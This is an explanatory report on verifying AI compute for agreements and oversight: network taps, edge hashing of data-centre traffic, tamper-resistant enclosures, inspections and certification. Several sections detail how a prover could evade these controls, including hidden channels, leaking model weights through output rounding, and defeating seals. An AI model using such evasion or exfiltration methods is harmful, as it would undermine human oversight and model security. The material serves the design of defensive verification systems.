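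### Work that never reaches the network card

These methods cover only data that passes through an interlock. If the interlock is in the network card, data that the accelerators exchange over NVLink bypasses it.

This gap has grown with the size of NVLink systems. AWS offers a system that connects 72 Blackwell GPUs by NVLink. The system's network connections carry 28.8 terabits per second in total, or 50 GB/s per GPU. AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6e UltraServers and P6 instances* lists NVLink bandwidth of up to 1.8 TB/s per GPU, which is 36 times as much. The interlocks can monitor only the traffic that enters or leaves the system as a whole.

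The 72 GPUs can perform 3.6 × 10¹⁷ eight-bit operations per second, so at peak speed a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take almost nine years, and one of 10²⁴ would take 32 days. Their 13.4 TB of memory can hold a model of up to about 840 billion weights during training, at 16 bytes per weight. An owner therefore could not hide one of the largest training runs inside such a system, but could secretly fine-tune or use a large model there.

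Encrypting NVLink, which NVIDIA supports for up to eight GPUs in its HGX B200 and B300 servers, does not solve this. On the older H100 and H200 servers, NVIDIA's attestation also covers the switches between the GPUs, so it can show which GPUs form a group. But the attestation comes from NVIDIA's own chips and does not let an outside guarantee processor refuse a connection. To refuse one, an interlock would have to sit on the NVLink connections and handle 36 times as much data.

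### Hashing all traffic at the edge of a cluster

A verifier could also place the gatekeeper further out, at the edge of the data centre. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose hashing everything that crosses this edge. They aim to make it infeasible for a prover to run undeclared work in the cluster and secretly get the results out.

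Every guarantee processor requires both sides to trust the same chip. This design avoids that problem by having each side bring its own processors and observe the other's through optical splitters. A splitter is a passive component that divides the light in a fibre between two outputs, giving a second party an exact copy of the signal. It contains no logic that anyone could compromise. Optical isolators stop the observer from sending anything back.

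A packet leaves the data centre in these steps:

1. Before the packet arrives, the prover's and the verifier's devices each choose random numbers and commit to them. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them. Neither side can control the result, because each had to commit before seeing the other's choice.
2. A device called an active warden overwrites parts of the packet's header that the sender could choose freely, such as port numbers. It uses the shared random numbers, or zeros where randomness is unnecessary.
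3. The warden holds packets in a buffer and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries no message.
4. The verifier's hash processor computes a hash over the contents of a group of packets.
5. The hash passes through a timing device that the prover controls, then goes to the verifier.

Splitters let both sides confirm that the warden used the agreed random numbers. The verifier's hash processor reads the prover's data, so the prover needs to know that the processor sends out only hashes. To check this, the prover receives a copy of every hash and can recompute it. The timing device prevents the hash processor from signalling through the timing of its hashes, and another splitter lets the verifier confirm that this device has not changed the hashes.

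Data centres usually decrypt incoming traffic at a gateway, so the device would sit just behind it. If the traffic stays encrypted inside the data centre, the device hashes the encrypted version and the prover keeps the keys for later.

### Challenging the hashes

The hashes alone reveal nothing about the work. The prover has to store all the underlying data, and the verifier can later pick any hash and require the prover to account for it. The prover then takes the matching inputs and outputs to a separate facility that both sides have secured. The facility repeats the computation and hashes the result. A few thousand random challenges are enough to detect false records even if they are a small share of the total, as when logged work is rechecked on a trusted processor.

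Using more packets per hash reduces the number of hashes to store but increases the recomputation needed for each challenge. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, and two answers take up 120 and 70 packets. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 packets of the second, so the facility has to recompute both.

Hashing very small groups of packets would also leak secrets. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a model's vocabulary and recover the text by matching the hashes. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a specialised chip can try 5.2 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month. If about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each point in a text, the chip could guess sequences of up to about seven tokens in that time. With 100 packets per hash, guessing would be infeasible.

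### Hidden channels

A prover who cannot send secret results openly may try to hide them in permitted traffic. Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much data each method of hiding could carry.

| Hiding place | Estimated capacity | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of port number | about 15 bits per connection | Random replacement |
| Number of packets sent in each 10-millisecond window | about 19 bits per window | Fixed number per connection |
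| Order of packets from different connections | potentially very high | Fixed order |
| Small deviations in a model's outputs | about 40 megabits per second | Exact reproduction of the outputs |
| Faked hardware failures | about 1 kilobit per day | Screening for unusual failure rates |

The fixed order of packets is essential because the order itself can carry information. A link of 100 gigabits per second carries about 62 million 200-byte packets per second. If 1,000 connections share the link, the choice of which one sends next can convey about ten bits, so packet order alone could carry some 600 megabits per second.

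The model's outputs are the largest remaining channel. If the auditor allows for rounding differences, the prover has some choice over which token the model outputs. Cankaya and colleagues put this freedom at 0.1 bits per token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second could then leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a 1 TB model in 2.3 days. This worst case assumes that every GPU is busy and the attacker controls every output.

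Exact reproduction of GPU arithmetic would remove this freedom. DeepSeek has published software that makes the outputs of its V4 model fully repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed, so this seems achievable in large commercial systems. Alternatively, the warden could choose each token. The cluster would send it the 50 or so most likely tokens, and the warden would add enough noise to mask any rounding differences before choosing one. This would add microseconds to a step that takes about 30 milliseconds.

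The design does not limit hidden messages sent into the cluster. Users' prompts are free text, so an owner can easily hide instructions or data in them. Rewriting every prompt could prevent this but might make the answers worse.

### Estimated cost and missing evidence

Hashing all traffic that leaves a data centre is affordable because there is much less of it than traffic inside. For 100,000 Hopper GPUs that together produce 200 million tokens per second, Cankaya and colleagues assume that each token leaves in its own 200-byte packet, for a total of 40 GB per second. Twelve hashing circuits could keep up, using about 13% of an FPGA that costs around $4,000.

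Storing a year of this traffic would take 1,260 petabytes. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre, not counting the servers around them. The storage actually needed should be much smaller, since nearly all of each packet is standard text that the prover could regenerate. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device.

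Nobody has yet built such a gatekeeper. A simulation in Python handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre carries roughly 2,600 times as much. The individual parts are more mature. Other researchers have built active wardens for links of 100 gigabits per second, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of FPGA-based taps to record trading.

The design also assumes that data can leave the building only through the device. An owner could try to signal by radio, through the power lines or even with heat, and someone could carry out a drive. The design relies on physical monitoring to prevent this.

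Even a perfect device would not detect secret work whose results stay inside the cluster or fit into a few bits. An owner could test a forbidden training method and send out only whether it worked. A secretly trained model that answered users would be easier to catch, because its outputs would not match those of the declared weights. To rule out other hidden work, the verifier needs to know how much computing the cluster could have done and whether the declared jobs account for nearly all of it.

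### Network taps as one of six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes network taps as one of six largely independent layers of verification. The others are security features inside AI chips, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer should eventually be able to reveal violations on its own, so that an agreement does not collapse if one layer fails. Baker and colleagues treat flexHEG as a version of the network-tap layer.

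Their own sketch places taps inside the cluster to record random samples of what accelerators send and receive, including the programs they run. A secured group of computers then reruns some of these programs and checks whether the recorded traffic fits the job the prover declared. Sampling is necessary because a tap that recorded 1 TB per second would quickly run out of storage.

A tap's position determines how much data it must handle and how much it misses. The table combines AWS's Blackwell figures with the estimate by Cankaya and colleagues for a Hopper cluster.

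| Position of the tap | Data rate per GPU | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| On each GPU's NVLink connections | up to 1.8 TB/s | Work inside one GPU |
| On the network card | 50 GB/s | Work inside one NVLink system |
| At the edge of the data centre | about 0.4 MB/s | All work inside the data centre |

Taps on individual GPUs would provide the strongest evidence, but NVLink is proprietary, so manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced hardware. Each GPU might also need its own tap, which would mean millions of devices. Taps farther from the GPUs are much easier to install. Baker and colleagues regard these taps as a supplement to repeating parts of the declared work, and doubt that they could provide an independent guarantee.

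Encryption is a further obstacle for a tap between two accelerators, which records only unreadable data if the accelerators encrypt their traffic, as they do in NVIDIA's confidential mode. The prover would have to switch the encryption off or share the keys with the computers that analyse the recordings. An interlock avoids this problem because it encrypts the data itself and can read it first.

The analysis is the least developed part. Nobody yet knows how to show from a cluster's traffic that the cluster ran only the declared job. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could derive the expected traffic from the declared code or try to reconstruct the code from the traffic. Cankaya and colleagues' edge device avoids this problem because it only has to match outputs to inputs, but this means it provides no direct evidence about what happens in between. The same group is preparing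 a separate paper on taps for the network inside a cluster.

Some imprecision would remain in any case. Baker and colleagues consider external devices most useful while a small share of undeclared computing does little harm. That share becomes more dangerous as developers learn to train capable models with less computation. Baker and colleagues propose tracking AI chips from the factory until their destruction to find data centres the prover never declared.

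## How external roots of trust are protected and tested against attack

An external root of trust is usually easier for an attacker to reach than one on the accelerator die, so its security depends heavily on the enclosure around it. Confidence in that security should be based on how hard independent testers have tried to break it.

### Four threat settings

Petrie and Aarne distinguish four settings for flexHEG devices.

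| Setting | Likely attacker | Devices to defeat | What the enclosure must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic oversight | A company acting in secret through a few employees | Many, for a large training run | Show marks of tampering |
| Treaty verification | A state acting in secret with hundreds of specialists | Thousands | Show marks of tampering |
| Treaty enforcement | A state that openly breaks its commitments | Thousands or millions | Disable the accelerator before the attack succeeds |
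| Protection of model weights | A foreign spy or rogue employee | One | Erase keys and data before the attacker can read them |

The number of devices determines which of the attacker's costs matters most. Suppose it costs F to develop an attack and c to try it on one device. A share s of the attempts succeeds, and each failure destroys an accelerator worth v. To get N working accelerators free of their restrictions, the attacker pays about

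F + Nc/s + Nv(1 − s)/s.

Suppose c = $2,000, v = $30,000 and s = 1/2. Successfully attacking 10,000 accelerators would cost $40 million in attempts and $300 million in destroyed accelerators, in addition to F. For a single accelerator, these two costs total $34,000, so F is almost the whole cost. An enclosure that destroys half of the accelerators under attack would therefore be expensive for a state that wants to free its whole stock, but it would hardly deter a thief, who can try again on another machine with the same weights.

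Nobody outside governments knows realistic values for c and s. Petrie and Aarne think that a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but that the cost per device is hard to estimate. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against state-level tampering as an open problem.

### Enclosures

A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has broken in but does not stop them. It can consist of seals, locks and cameras, and needs no battery. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to accelerators would take two to ten person-years. Many of these methods come from nuclear inspections, although some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated.

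*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that AI hardware should be tamper-evident, as in nuclear inspections, rather than absolutely tamper-proof. This argument is convincing for provers who want to avoid detection, but not for a state that has openly left an agreement or for a thief, who has the weights before anyone notices a broken seal.

A tamper-responsive enclosure reacts immediately to tampering. A fine conductor runs back and forth through its walls, and a circuit continuously measures the conductor's resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone drills or cuts through the conductor. Other sensors detect radiation, lasers, abnormal voltages and sudden temperature changes. A battery keeps them working when the main power is off.

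The right response to tampering depends on the device's purpose. To protect weights, the device has to erase its keys and data and alert the owner, who might otherwise keep using a compromised machine. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator regularly send a signal that all is well, and that the owner investigate any accelerator that stops sending it. To enforce a treaty, the device has to disable the accelerator permanently, for example by discharging capacitors into critical parts of the chip.

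Mechanisms that destroy an accelerator in response to tampering also need testing. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a BSides Las Vegas talk, reports mixed results from eight trials of explosive destruction. False alarms are costly. If 1% of 10,000 enclosures triggered by mistake each year, the owner would lose 100 working accelerators.

Commercial security modules respond less drastically to tampering. Entrust's *Physical security of the nShield Connect* explains that after a tamper event, the module stops its cryptographic operations and the operator has to reset it to factory settings. Vibration or a fan replacement does not trigger this response. The operator can also turn the response off, which is reasonable when owners are protecting their own keys but unacceptable when the owner is the prover.

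An enclosure can also derive a key from its own physical structure. This uses a physically unclonable function (PUF), which turns tiny manufacturing differences into a secret number:

1. The factory embeds a conductive mesh in the enclosure's walls. No two meshes have exactly the same electrical properties.
2. At each start, a circuit inside the enclosure measures the mesh and derives a key K from the result.
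3. The device uses K to decrypt its attestation key and other important data.
4. If someone has cut the mesh, the measurements change and K comes out wrong. The device can then no longer sign reports or read its data.

A device that derives K needs no battery, because it does not store K while the power is off. But deriving K can take seconds, and some attacks require a response within milliseconds, so a running device still needs active sensors. K also passes through wires and registers whenever the device uses it, and an attacker might read it there.

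Treaty enforcement faces a further difficulty because losing K disables an accelerator only if K protects something the accelerator needs to work, such as its firmware. If all accelerators use the same firmware, one leaked copy could make them all usable again.

### Cooling and repairs

Secure enclosures have protected cryptographic processors for decades, but AI accelerators produce far more heat. NVIDIA's B200 can give off 1,200 W. If the protective layer lies between the chip and its cooler, all of this heat has to pass through it. For power P, thickness t, area A and thermal conductivity k, the temperature difference across the layer is

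ΔT = Pt / (kA).

A plastic film 0.1 mm thick has a thermal conductivity of about 0.2 W/(m·K). If it covered the roughly 1,600 mm² of silicon in a Blackwell GPU, the temperature difference across the film would be 375 °C, far more than any chip can survive. With a material that conducts heat 100 times as well, the difference would be just under 4 °C. The layer therefore has to be very thin and conduct heat very well, which rules out an ordinary mesh on plastic film.

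The alternative is to put the cooler inside the enclosure as well, but then the heat has to get out through the wall. If the coolant warms by 20 °C, removing 1,200 W takes about 50 litres of air per second or less than one litre of water per minute. Air therefore needs large openings, which Petrie and Aarne suggest filling with a metallised foam that leaves no straight path into the enclosure, and using radio waves to detect changes in the foam's shape. Water needs only narrow pipes, and could also circulate entirely inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop outside.

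AI data centres are moving to liquid cooling anyway. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) describes cold plates, which carry liquid directly over the chips. Liquid cooling should make secure enclosures easier to build.

One enclosure could also cover a whole server or rack, which requires fewer changes to each accelerator. But an attacker then has to defeat only one enclosure to reach many accelerators, and the enclosure has to be opened more often for repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, training was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. That is about 0.2 interruptions per GPU per year, or 14 per year for a rack of 72. Even if only a quarter of these required a repair, someone would have to open the rack three or four times a year, and an attacker could use each repair as cover for tampering. Spare accelerators inside the enclosure would reduce the number of repairs.

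Few organisations work on enclosures for AI accelerators. Cankaya and colleagues cite Happel (2026), which is the website of a start-up called TamperSec, not a technical paper. In a recruitment post on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h writes that TamperSec's enclosure prevents attackers from modifying AI chips at the scale of nanometres. The planned work includes sensor layers and conductive traces, and TamperSec was still looking for co-founders in late 2024. These posts contain no test results, so they show that people are interested in the problem, but not that the enclosure works.

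### What random inspections can find

Tamper evidence is useful only if someone looks for it. If a prover has altered 100 of 10,000 devices, inspecting 300 at random will find at least one altered device about 95% of the time, provided inspectors always recognise tampering. If they recognise it only some of the time, they need many more inspections.

| Chance of recognising an altered device | Chance of finding at least one in 300 inspections | Inspections needed for 95% |
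|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | about 300 |
| 50% | 78% | about 600 |
| 10% | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 0% | 0% | no number is enough |

The middle rows assume that inspectors miss altered devices at random. But a prover who has learned to open and restore one type of seal can do this on every device. The last row then applies, although the inspectors don't know it, and more inspections do not help. Testing the seals thoroughly in advance is therefore more valuable than adding inspections.

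Inspections also work poorly against small violations. If ten devices are altered, 300 inspections have only a 26% chance of finding at least one, and if a single device is altered, the chance is 3%. Ten monthly rounds would raise the chance for ten devices to about 95%, provided the devices stay altered. That is far too slow to prevent the theft of weights, which takes only one device.

The prover must also be unable to keep altered devices out of the sample. Petrie and Aarne warn that a company could tamper with a small number of devices and report them as lost. The verifier therefore needs a complete register of devices and a limit on how many may go missing. Inspections can also produce false alarms. If inspectors wrongly suspect 1% of intact devices, 300 inspections would produce about three false suspicions, as many as the altered devices they would expect to find. Each suspicion would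 need a more thorough examination before it could support an accusation.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that relies more on guards and inspections of the wiring. It uses seals, PUFs and signing keys, but never as the only protection. The system could use existing hardware, but the two sides would have to agree on permanent access to the building.

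### Certification

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. It has four levels, which for physical security mean roughly the following:

- Level 1 requires only ordinary commercial components.
- Level 2 adds evidence of tampering, such as seals.
- Level 3 adds a strong case and a circuit that erases secrets when someone opens a cover.
- Level 4 adds detection of intrusion from any direction and protection against abnormal voltages and temperatures.

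In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the highest rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. HashiCorp, a software company that partners with Private Machines, describes Private Machines' ENFORCER SRX1 as the first cloud-ready server certified to Level 4 of the older FIPS 140-2 standard. A whole server can therefore be certified at this level, as well as a small module. It is unknown whether a server full of accelerators that each draw about a kilowatt could be.

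Nobody has publicly broken any of the four devices. This is weaker evidence of their security than it seems, because their makers reveal little about the defences and a state that found a weakness would have good reason to keep it secret.

Certification also leaves gaps. Researchers at Cambridge extracted a key from an older IBM security processor, the 4758, by exploiting its software, without opening its enclosure. A certificate also covers only the part of a product inside a defined boundary. According to Entrust's documentation, the boundary for its module did not yet include the entire chassis. A guarantee processor's boundary would have to include its sensors and its connection to the accelerator, since an attacker could otherwise feed false readings to a certified chip.

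### Side channels, faults and public challenges

Side-channel testing looks for secrets that leak through a device's power consumption, timing or electromagnetic emissions. Researchers at NC State University used such leaks from an AI accelerator to recreate a model with 99.91% accuracy. The proposed SL5 security standard for AI developers requires shielded racks for the systems that process the most sensitive models, which should make these signals harder to pick up from outside. Shielding does not help against a prover who can work inside the rack.

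In fault-injection testing, the tester disturbs a chip, for example with voltage pulses or a laser, to see whether a security check gives the wrong answer. One defence is to perform each check twice. If a disturbance has a 1 in 1,000 chance of defeating one check, and the two checks fail independently, it has a 1 in a million chance of defeating both. At ten attempts per second, the average time to success rises from 100 seconds to 28 hours. That might stop a brief attack but not a prover who has the device for years, so the chip would also have to lock itself after repeated failures.

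Public challenges let outsiders try any method of attack. In August 2024, Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person who could extract a secret from its RP2350 microcontroller. When nobody succeeded within the first month, the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. In January 2025 it announced four valid entries, all of which required physical access to the chip.

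The RP2350 is a cheap chip, and a guarantee processor could have stronger defences. Still, the result shows that short tests can be misleading. After one month, the chip appeared to have resisted the attackers, but four months later there were four known ways to break it. Petrie and Aarne cite the challenge when they recommend protecting the guarantee processor against voltage glitches and similar attacks, even when it is inside a secure enclosure.

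### Proofs and open designs

Formal verification can prove the absence of flaws within a precise model, whereas testing can only find them. An engineer states a property, such as "no unapproved job ever starts", and a program proves that the property holds for every possible input. NVIDIA appears to have used this method for the security logic on its GPUs' microcontrollers.

A formal proof covers only the model of the design and the stated property. It does not rule out a laser flipping a bit, a factory building a different circuit, or a flaw in a neighbouring component. The Fabricked attack, for instance, defeated AMD's security processor by misconfiguring the interconnect around it. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect formal verification to work well for the guarantee processor's logic and firmware, but much less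 well for its enclosure.

Open designs let every party check the logic for itself. OpenTitan is an open-source design for a root-of-trust chip, and Caliptra is an open root of trust designed to be built into larger data-centre chips. Aarne and Petrie consider both promising starting points for a guarantee processor, together with seL4, an open operating system kernel. They point out that such projects usually have limited resources, which governments could easily increase.

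If a manufacturer built Caliptra into its accelerator die, outsiders could study the design but would still have to rely on the manufacturer's assurance that the finished chip matches it. A separate OpenTitan chip would be easier to inspect.

Publishing a design also does not guarantee that reviewers will find a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention the suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted one in Dual_EC_DRBG, a public standard for generating random numbers. They recommend that rival states design the most sensitive parts together and justify every choice to one another. This joint process matters most for the enclosure, because physical defences are less well understood than cryptography.

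### AI-assisted verification

Much of the work of checking a chip design is manual, and AI can speed it up. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, tried this on NVDLA, an open-source AI accelerator from NVIDIA. They chose the module that receives configuration requests and forwards them to the rest of the accelerator. An automated system based on language models then did the following:

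1. It listed what needed protection, including the requests and the circuits that decode their addresses.
2. It noticed that the requests contain no information about the sender's privileges.
3. It wrote tests in which an unprivileged sender tries to reach other parts of the accelerator.
4. It ran 31 requests in a simulation. The module forwarded 30 of them, which the system flagged as security violations. The remaining request went to an unused address.

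The 30 violations all reflect one missing check, so they should count as one flaw. The system also did not show that anyone can attack a real product this way, because another component may block unprivileged requests before they reach the module. Hasan and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to this one module and stress that simulation and formal proofs must back up the output of language models.

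The experiment is still encouraging for open designs. If AI makes expert review cheaper, each party to an agreement could examine the whole guarantee processor with its own tools instead of relying on one shared audit. Examining a closed design this way requires the manufacturer's cooperation. The same tools would also help attackers look for flaws.

### Comparing chips with their published design

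Inspectors need images of the circuits to compare randomly chosen chips with their published layout. In 2023, the hardware designer Andrew Huang introduced a cheap way to photograph a chip through its back with infrared light, which passes through silicon. The chip remains intact and can stay on its circuit board.

According to *Name that Ware, January 2023*, a post on Huang's blog, such images can reveal a completely different chip, an added block of working memory, extra connections to the outside, or an added read-only memory of more than a few hundred bits. An attacker would therefore have difficulty adding a large hidden program, but a backdoor of a few transistors could still escape notice.

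Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, reviewed the available countermeasures and found that none provides enough protection alone. According to Cankaya and colleagues' summary of the study, the threats include malicious circuits bought from other companies, substituted dies, and changes to the chemical doping of individual transistors. A doping change can leave the visible layout the same. None of these flaws can be repaired once the chip is installed. Ilhan and colleagues recommend combining several methods, concentrating on the most critical chips, and giving the task to neutral organisations.

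The number of chips to inspect depends on how the attacker works. A backdoor in the factory's master pattern appears in every chip. One sufficiently detailed examination can expose it, so inspectors should analyze a few chips slowly and thoroughly. If the attacker swaps only 1% of the chips after manufacture, inspectors need about 300 samples, so they should use a quick method such as infrared imaging.

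### Redundant processors

Parties that cannot agree on a trustworthy supplier could use the three voting processors that Petrie and Aarne suggest. Two of the processors would have to be corrupt to approve a forbidden action or block a permitted one.

Aarne and Petrie describe a simpler version for two rival blocs. Each bloc supplies one processor, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A false approval is then possible only if both processors are compromised, but either bloc can shut down the other's accelerators by making its own processor disagree. Both arrangements also fail if all the processors share a flaw, for example because they follow the same faulty specification.

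The component that compares the outputs needs protection too. Aarne and Petrie suggest placing it inside several nested enclosures, each from a different bloc. Duplicating the security hardware might raise its cost from 5% to 10% of the accelerator's, which they consider tolerable. The blocs could also build enclosures for each other's accelerators, so that each would want to make its enclosures hard to open. This would not work for guarantee processors, because a bloc could hide a flaw in them that restricts its rival's chips.

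*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes much more redundancy, with thousands of small security blocks spread across the accelerator die. Each block would check whether the owner has a valid licence. Ansari estimates that a block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would have fewer than 400 million, which is less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

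An attacker would have to disable many licence-checking blocks on every chip, whereas a guarantee processor is a single point of failure. But the blocks are part of the accelerator die, so the verifier again depends on the accelerator's manufacturer. They also check licences rather than computations. The design could therefore complement an external root of trust, for instance by halting the accelerator if the external root stops issuing licences.

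### The SL5 standard and current accelerators

The SL5 standard is the most demanding public list of requirements for AI hardware. Thiergart and colleagues published a preliminary draft in March 2026, aiming to make this level of security achievable by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who spend years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion.

| Requirement for accelerators | State of existing hardware |
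|---|---|
| Built-in root of trust with a hardware identity, protected keys and attestation | NVIDIA's confidential GPUs have one, but its design is closed |
| Memory isolation that the accelerator controls without relying on the host | Blackwell depends on the host processor's TEE; Ascend-CC, a research design, does not |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Works on eight-GPU Blackwell servers; NVIDIA has announced it for racks of 72 GPUs |
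| Tamper protection for the compute cores and memory | Commercial threat models exclude physical attacks |
| Assurance that only authorised code runs | Blackwell depends on the host processor's TEE |

Progress on encrypted links is recent. NVIDIA presented its Vera Rubin NVL72 in January 2026, and VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts all connections among its 72 GPUs and 36 host processors. Physical protection is the largest gap and the hardest to close quickly. Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop.

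Current accelerators cannot stop an attacker from combining several authorised operations to leak data. One remedy would be to allow only a small set of programs and verify that no combination of them can leak data.

The standard requires a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, so it does not rely on the accelerator alone. At one megabit per second, for example, copying a 1 TB model would take 93 days. Connections between buildings must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, each certified to at least FIPS 140-3 Level 3. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) similarly proposes dividing a data centre into strictly separate parts, with one-way connections and formally verified components. RAND considers such a facility possible with proven technology.

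Both proposals help owners protect their own models. SL5 requires a root of trust inside the accelerator because an AI company can choose its supplier and guard its building. A foreign verifier can do neither, so an accelerator that met every SL5 requirement could still leave the verifier dependent on a manufacturer it distrusts. Much of the engineering, especially the tamper protection, would be useful to both AI companies and foreign verifiers.

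### Tests of each design so far

For the designs in the earlier sections, the published tests are very uneven.

| Design | Published tests | Not yet tested |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's confidential GPUs | Outside analysis of the H100; physical attack on the host processor's TEE (TEE.fail) | Probing inside the GPU package |
| Graphcore's CCU | Functional checks of the new circuits; speed measurements | Deliberate attacks of any kind |
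| WADJET | Proof of the release logic; 14,700 altered or repeated jobs on real hardware | Physical attacks; reconfiguration of the chip by its owner |
| Rechecking by a trusted host | Simulated cheating during training; successful bus-probe attacks on the TEEs it uses | The complete system against an owner with physical access |
| Guarantee chiplet under the HBM | None | Everything, as no prototype is known |
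| Active interposer | Forged messages in simulations | A manufactured chip with the security logic |
| Interlock in the network card | None for flexHEG; outside review and a partial proof for Amazon's Nitro | Use against the card's own operator |
| Gateway at the edge of the data centre | Software simulation | Attacks on a physical device |

The most serious attacks in this table succeeded against commercial processors, because researchers could buy them and take them apart. Designs meant for parties that distrust each other have faced much weaker tests, and none of those tests used a root of trust inside a secure enclosure on a working accelerator. Petrie and Aarne's development plan includes attacks by outside experts on the enclosure, the guarantee processor and the software that checks the workloads. The experts could test the enclosure first, since the plan relies on existing methods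 for it and the other components depend on its protection.
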